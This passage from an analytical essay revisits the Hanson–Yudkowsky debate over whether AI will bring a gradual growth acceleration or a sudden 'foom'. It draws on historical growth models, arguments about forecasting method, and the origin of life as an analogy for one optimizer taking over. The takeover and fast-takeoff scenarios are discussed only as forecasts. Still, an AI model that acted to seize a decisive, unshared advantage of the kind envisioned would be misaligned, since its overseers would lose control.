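The same history can also be read as one long acceleration with random shocks. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, modeled output since 10,000 B.C. this way. Without the shocks, the growth rate is *s* × *y^B*, where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, each doubling tends to come sooner than the last, and the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55, and the median date for infinity was 2047. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports the same median year.

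Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. The model also underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions each time. This suggests that the nineteenth century did break with the past, as in Hanson's model.

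Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the case for smooth acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He argued that a model with three exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong, and that plain exponentials match the data since 1500 very badly. Hanson's gradual blending answers much of the second objection but adds adjustable numbers. His preferred model has eight, while a simple hyperbola has two or three, so his comparison of 1.7% with 10% makes the modes look better than they should.

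In the same discussion, Roodman criticized Hanson's paper for not specifying how its errors should behave. Without that, we can't use a small average error to work out how much likelier the data are under one model than under another. Hanson had noticed that the errors in his four-curve version came in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Neighboring points therefore tend to fall on the same side of the curve, so the 54 points contain much less information than 54 independent measurements would.

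Hanson's side has a good reply in *Phase transitions and AGI*, which notes that output per person in the United States and Britain has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries. That is strange if growth always accelerates. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains this in a way that would suit either camp. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. As families grew richer, they began to have fewer children, so this feedback loop weakened and growth steadied. AI could restore the loop, because an economy can turn its output into more machine workers.

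The two kinds of model differ more in their accounts of the past than in their predictions. Roodman pointed out that extending Hanson's series by one more step would bring yet another era within days, with a doubling time of seconds. Garfinkel's doubts are a bigger problem for Hanson because they leave open the possibility that the Industrial Revolution was a single event and that no similar jump will follow.

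### World growth up to 2026

So far the economy has grown more slowly than Hanson's model implies. In the fitted curve, world output grows by about 5.5% a year at the midpoint of the transition, in 2020. SUFE's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* (2026) gives 2.7% for 2025 and expects about the same through 2027. Visa's *A far-from-average year ahead* gives 2.9% for 2025 and forecasts 2.7% for 2026, a rate at which output doubles in 26 years.

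Roodman's figures, which adjust for price differences between countries, come closer to Hanson's curve. They show output doubling between 2000 and 2019, while the curve implies about 2.7-fold growth. Roodman's own model did no better, since it also predicted faster growth after 1990 than occurred.

The slowdown counts against the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, and so against the forecast of one to two weeks. It counts much less against the general idea of another jump in growth, because dividing a 26-year doubling time by 60 to 250 would still give five weeks to five months.

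Steady growth doesn't rule out an approaching new era either, because a new mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy. Christiano gave the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth. If it doubles every two years, then six years earlier it would make up little more than 1% of the economy and add about half a point, which is hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

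## When to extrapolate from history and when to reason from causes

In "The Weak Inside View", posted on 18 November, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's growth forecast because a trend may not continue if its causes change. The next day he offered the origin of life as his historical example. Hanson replied that forecasters choose between concepts rather than between trends and causes. By 20 November the two were arguing about where good concepts come from.

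### Three kinds of forecasting problem

Yudkowsky's "The Weak Inside View" begins with problems whose parts people understand precisely. In these cases, engineers can calculate how something will behave even if nobody has built one before. They could plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch, and they can verify a computer chip before anyone manufactures it. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the strong inside view.

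Yudkowsky thought the outside view works best for ordinary projects, such as writing a textbook, where nobody can calculate every delay but many people have done almost the same thing.

That leaves events that are new and have new causes. Yudkowsky thought the outside view fails here, because people just argue about which past cases count as similar. He recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means thinking through the process that will produce the outcome and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where one side has much more support.

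Yudkowsky had worked out much of this in June, in a dialogue called *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. A skeptic, Phaecrinon, asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. Plato can only answer that his comparison is self-evident. Phaecrinon thinks that people who disagree about causes can at least test their claims, while people who start from different reference classes have no way to continue the argument. Plato gets a good last word, though, objecting that two people may find causes easier to discuss and still be "only coming to agreement on folly".

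### Moore's law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He had once used it to estimate when computers would match the human brain, but he gave this up when he realized that the hardware a mind needs depends on the mind's design. In 2008 he still accepted extending the trend to 2015. He objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, which he thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil was doing. Human engineers had produced the trend, he argued, and after that point they would no longer be doing the work.

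Yudkowsky was sure that progress would speed up if better-designed minds, running a million times faster, replaced those engineers. He said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down, but he would not say how much faster it would go. He did not assume that growth would stay exponential, since computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop.

He was right to be cautious about the size of the speedup. Suppose a doubling takes two years. If engineers spend all of that time thinking, making them think a million times faster cuts the doubling time to about a minute. If half of the time goes to building factories and running experiments at the old speed, the doubling time falls only to about a year. So it is safe to conclude that progress speeds up, but the speedup could be twofold or a millionfold.

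A foom needs something much closer to the minute than to the year. Yudkowsky thought he could reach that conclusion without precise numbers, because a smooth, gradual takeoff would require growth curves within a narrow range. In a comment on 21 November he counted this among the "obvious questions" that a rough theory can answer. In the simple model above, though, a foom is what requires the narrow range, because the doubling time drops below a week only if less than about 1% of the work stays at the old speed. The model leaves out the feedback Yudkowsky relied on, and fast minds might well find ways to shorten the experiments. But how much they could shorten them is also a quantitative question. One reader of *The Weak Inside View* made a similar complaint, asking whether the support in this example was lopsided enough, and on which side.

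### The first molecule to copy itself

Yudkowsky's reasoning about causes centers on optimization, his term for any process that finds rare good designs among many possible ones. A random arrangement of a car's parts would almost never be a vehicle of any kind. He measured this rarity in bits, where each extra bit halves the chance of finding something as good by luck. Something with forty bits of optimization turns up about once in 2^40, or roughly a trillion, random samples.

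"The First World Takeover" describes the universe before life as governed only by luck. How common something was depended on how likely it was to form and how long it lasted. Some stars burned longer or brighter than others, but they did not pass these traits on to other stars. There was no cumulative search, in which each attempt builds on earlier successes.

Then a molecule, or perhaps a ring of chemicals that helped one another form, began to make copies of itself. If it had a 10^-30 chance of forming and made 10^10 copies, someone examining an object at random would now have a 10^-20 chance of finding one. Yudkowsky thought errors in the copying mattered far more than this increase. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became common, and their own errors led to even better copiers.

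He did not measure life's progress by the amount of living matter. Replacing the first few tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have reduced life's total mass but advanced its evolution by billions of years.

An observer who knew only the earlier universe would have had no trend from which to predict a squirrel. Yudkowsky concluded that only a model of the causes could have revealed what was coming. But he admitted that he might have failed at this himself, by noticing a new reason for something to become common and then expecting it "to hit the walls of the tidal pool and stop". So extrapolation would have failed in this case, but the weak inside view would not have succeeded either.

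Yudkowsky's example is also the most favorable he could have chosen. Any method that expects the future to resemble the past looks bad when judged by the sharpest break in history. A fair test would also include the times when something new appeared and little came of it. One reader of *The First World Takeover* took the argument to mean that present models are useless for predicting what such an event would bring. If that is right, the argument counts against Yudkowsky's models as much as Hanson's.

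### Whether one lineage won without sharing

Yudkowsky wrote that a handful of atoms had once "seized the reins of Destiny", and that there was no question of sharing or trading improvements because nothing else was searching. Hanson similarly wrote in "Friendliness Factors" that our form of life seemed to have wiped out every other form on Earth. Biologists still think all known cells share an ancestor, but recent work makes it less clear that one lineage defeated its rivals and kept its inventions to itself.

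That ancestor, known as LUCA (the last universal common ancestor), was much more complex than the first replicator. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had genes for about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria. It had a simple immune system, which suggests that it was already fighting viruses. They also inferred that it lived among other microbes whose lineages later died out. The collision that formed the Moon, about 4.5 billion years ago, would have sterilized the planet, so the search may have had up to 300 million years to get from chemistry to LUCA.

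Descent from one ancestor does not show that this ancestor had any great advantage. Fournier (2024) points out in *Stem Life* that common descent is inevitable because of the way lineages branch and die out. Surnames work the same way. In an isolated village where children take their father's name and nobody invents a new one, names disappear by chance until everyone shares one, even if the family it came from was never richer or healthier than the rest.

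The lineages that died out also seem to have left genes in the surviving one. Microbes can acquire genes from organisms that are not their parents, a process called horizontal gene transfer. Fournier, Andam and Gogarten (2015), in *Ancient horizontal gene transfer and the last common ancestors*, studied the enzymes that prepare amino acids for use in proteins. One of them handles pyrrolysine, an amino acid that only a few microbes use. This enzyme branches off from the family tree before LUCA, whereas an enzyme that had evolved recently in those microbes should be closely related to one of their others. Fournier and colleagues suggest that it evolved in a separate and perhaps extinct lineage, which passed it to the descendants of LUCA.

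Sharing may even explain why nearly all cells use the same genetic code to turn genes into proteins. A cell can't make proper use of a gene written in a different code. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, a 2017 review, endorses an argument by Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld that a single code survived because early life depended on extensive gene exchange. The evidence is mixed. *The Role of Mutations, Addition of Amino Acids*, a 2025 simulation of many early codes, found that codes ended up with lower fitness when they exchanged information more often.

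Much of this will stay uncertain. *DPANN Archaea and CPR Bacteria*, a 2025 review, reports that researchers still disagree about whether LUCA was a cell or a looser community of genetic material. *Universal paralogs provide a window into evolution* (Goldman, Fournier and Kaçar, 2026) surveys the few known gene families that had duplicated before LUCA. In *A window into evolution before the tree of life* (2026), Fournier calls the history of these families "the only information we will ever have" about the earliest cells.

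Yudkowsky's narrow claim about the first replicator holds up, because its nonliving surroundings had no improvements to trade. But unlike a leading AI project, the first replicator had no competitors that were also searching for improvements. The later period is a better comparison, because many lineages existed together then, and the evidence suggests they copied a good deal from one another. That is closer to what Hanson called information leaks. Such copying does not rule out a lasting winner, since one lineage did outlive the others.

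### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson accepted almost all of Yudkowsky's history. He thought life had probably begun before the Earth formed, but said this hardly mattered. Yudkowsky suggested they might still differ over interpretation or emphasis, and Hanson answered that he would rather look for more direct disagreements.

Hanson objected to the way Yudkowsky sorted arguments into surface analogies and inside views. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he wrote that all such arguments rely on abstractions, descriptions that keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. The features that matter depend on the purpose. To calculate how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy lost in recoil. To calculate the cost of carrying it, we need its volume and mass. A hammer and a mask may have similar texture and color, which matters for how they would look on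 a wall but not for the cost of carrying them. So Hanson thought it was a mistake to call some features deep and others shallow. He claimed that researchers studying innovation and growth had identified useful features for thinking about AI, and that the arrival of humans, farming and industry were similar in those respects.

Yudkowsky replied in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that Hanson had skipped the hard part, which is finding the right abstraction. Volume and mass alone don't determine how awkward a tool is to carry, because a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and is still a nuisance. We notice this by imagining someone trying to pack it, which is reasoning about causes. He also pointed out that Hanson's examples all involved examining the hammer itself, whereas Hanson's predictions about AI relied on grouping it with other things, such as farming.

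He illustrated the difference with the death of Socrates. One person predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Another has never seen hemlock kill anyone but knows some biochemistry, and predicts that coniine, a poison in the plant, will disrupt the connections between Socrates's nerves and muscles. Both are right, but only the person who knows biochemistry could have predicted the first death from hemlock.

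Hemlock is an easy case for causal reasoning, though. Chemists have tested their ideas about organic molecules many times, so predicting its effect is close to the strong inside view that engineers use for rockets. Yudkowsky's theory of optimization had no such record of testing. The Athenians also knew what hemlock did without any biochemistry.

Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's category is harder to dismiss. Hanson used one word, "singularity", for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky thought this was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". If these events belong together, it is natural to expect the next one to resemble the others, but whether they do is the main point in dispute.

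Hanson answered that he had not just picked a list of events. Yudkowsky's scenario involved a mostly autonomous system whose power depended on its knowledge and whose growth suddenly sped up. He said economists had studied systems like that, and thousands of them had tested their concepts over decades. That is a good reason to use growth theory, but it gives less support to Hanson's forecast. The series of growth jumps came from his own working paper. Other economists had tested general ideas about how labor, capital and knowledge produce growth, and they had tested them on economies run by people.

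### Changes to the process of improvement

Yudkowsky offered a causal account of history that separates two levels. The object level is what gets improved, such as cats or steam engines, and the meta level is the process that improves it, such as natural selection or the human brain. In June 2008 he had argued that changes at the meta level, such as sex, writing and science, are rare but begin new eras, and that an AI able to redesign itself would be the first optimizer with no meta level it could not change. Hanson replied that, if so, the largest known speedups should coincide with such changes, and they do not. He said that perhaps two of five dramatic events in the fossil record fit, that the jumps for humans, farming and industry look about equal in size, and that writing seems to have resulted from farming rather than caused it. Yudkowsky answered on 21 November, in "Observing Optimization",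 that growth rates measure the wrong thing. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy, and the supply of rabbits is fixed, evolution has produced a better hunter but the land supports about 9% fewer wolves. He would have measured how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky could connect them to some other data.

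The wolf example shows that population is a poor measure of design, but Hanson was right to ask for evidence. Yudkowsky proposed a better measure but gave no measurements. Anyone who expects a great speedup from the next meta-level change should be able to find some trace of the earlier ones.

### Checking the two methods

Yudkowsky thought it would be interesting to see which method had done better when the two gave opposite answers. He couldn't think of a historical case, but said he might just not know enough history. Without such a record, we can't tell how often the weak inside view works. The requirement of lopsided support is also too loose, because a forecaster whose prediction fails can always decide afterward that the support wasn't so lopsided.

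Hanson's method has the same weakness in the choice of reference class. If AI takes over suddenly, people can say it resembled the origin of life, and if growth speeds up everywhere at once, they can say it resembled farming. Yudkowsky had tried to prevent this years earlier, when he and Hanson argued on a mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that an outside view needs cases that are almost like repeated draws from the same barrel, so that a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. He counted everything else as analogy, which people tend to choose after deciding on the answer.

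By that standard, neither Hanson's three or four growth jumps nor a comparison between AI and the first replicator counts as an outside view. Yudkowsky made that comparison himself in 2008, though he said it concerned only the size of the event.

Hanson thought the standard was far too strict. In the same exchange, he proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find when he chose the class, and asked why not use predictions by people whose names end in N. That worry is fair if one person picks both the class and the examples, but much less serious if the two sides agree on the rules first and someone else collects the cases. Such a study would show how much to trust people who believe their case has no precedent, though it would not settle what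 AI will do.

Hanson later agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Forecasters near the outside end rely on simple features that many people have found useful, while those near the inside end use concepts about how a thing works and longer chains of inference. We can therefore compare arguments by how many steps they have and how well people have tested each step. Five independent steps that are each 90% likely to hold will all hold only 59% of the time. Hanson's growth forecast has fewer steps, but one of them is the large assumption that a jump with new causes will be about as big as earlier jumps.

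The recent speedup in AI research, which METR measured at Anthropic, does little to decide between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that progress should speed up as machines take over the thinking, but Hanson also expected growth to speed up when machines replace human labor. A useful test needs a numerical prediction on which the two differ. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) proposed that each side write down curves for how much extra intelligence a given investment produces, then state which curves it thinks history has ruled out. Hanson had suggested a similar test in Oxford.
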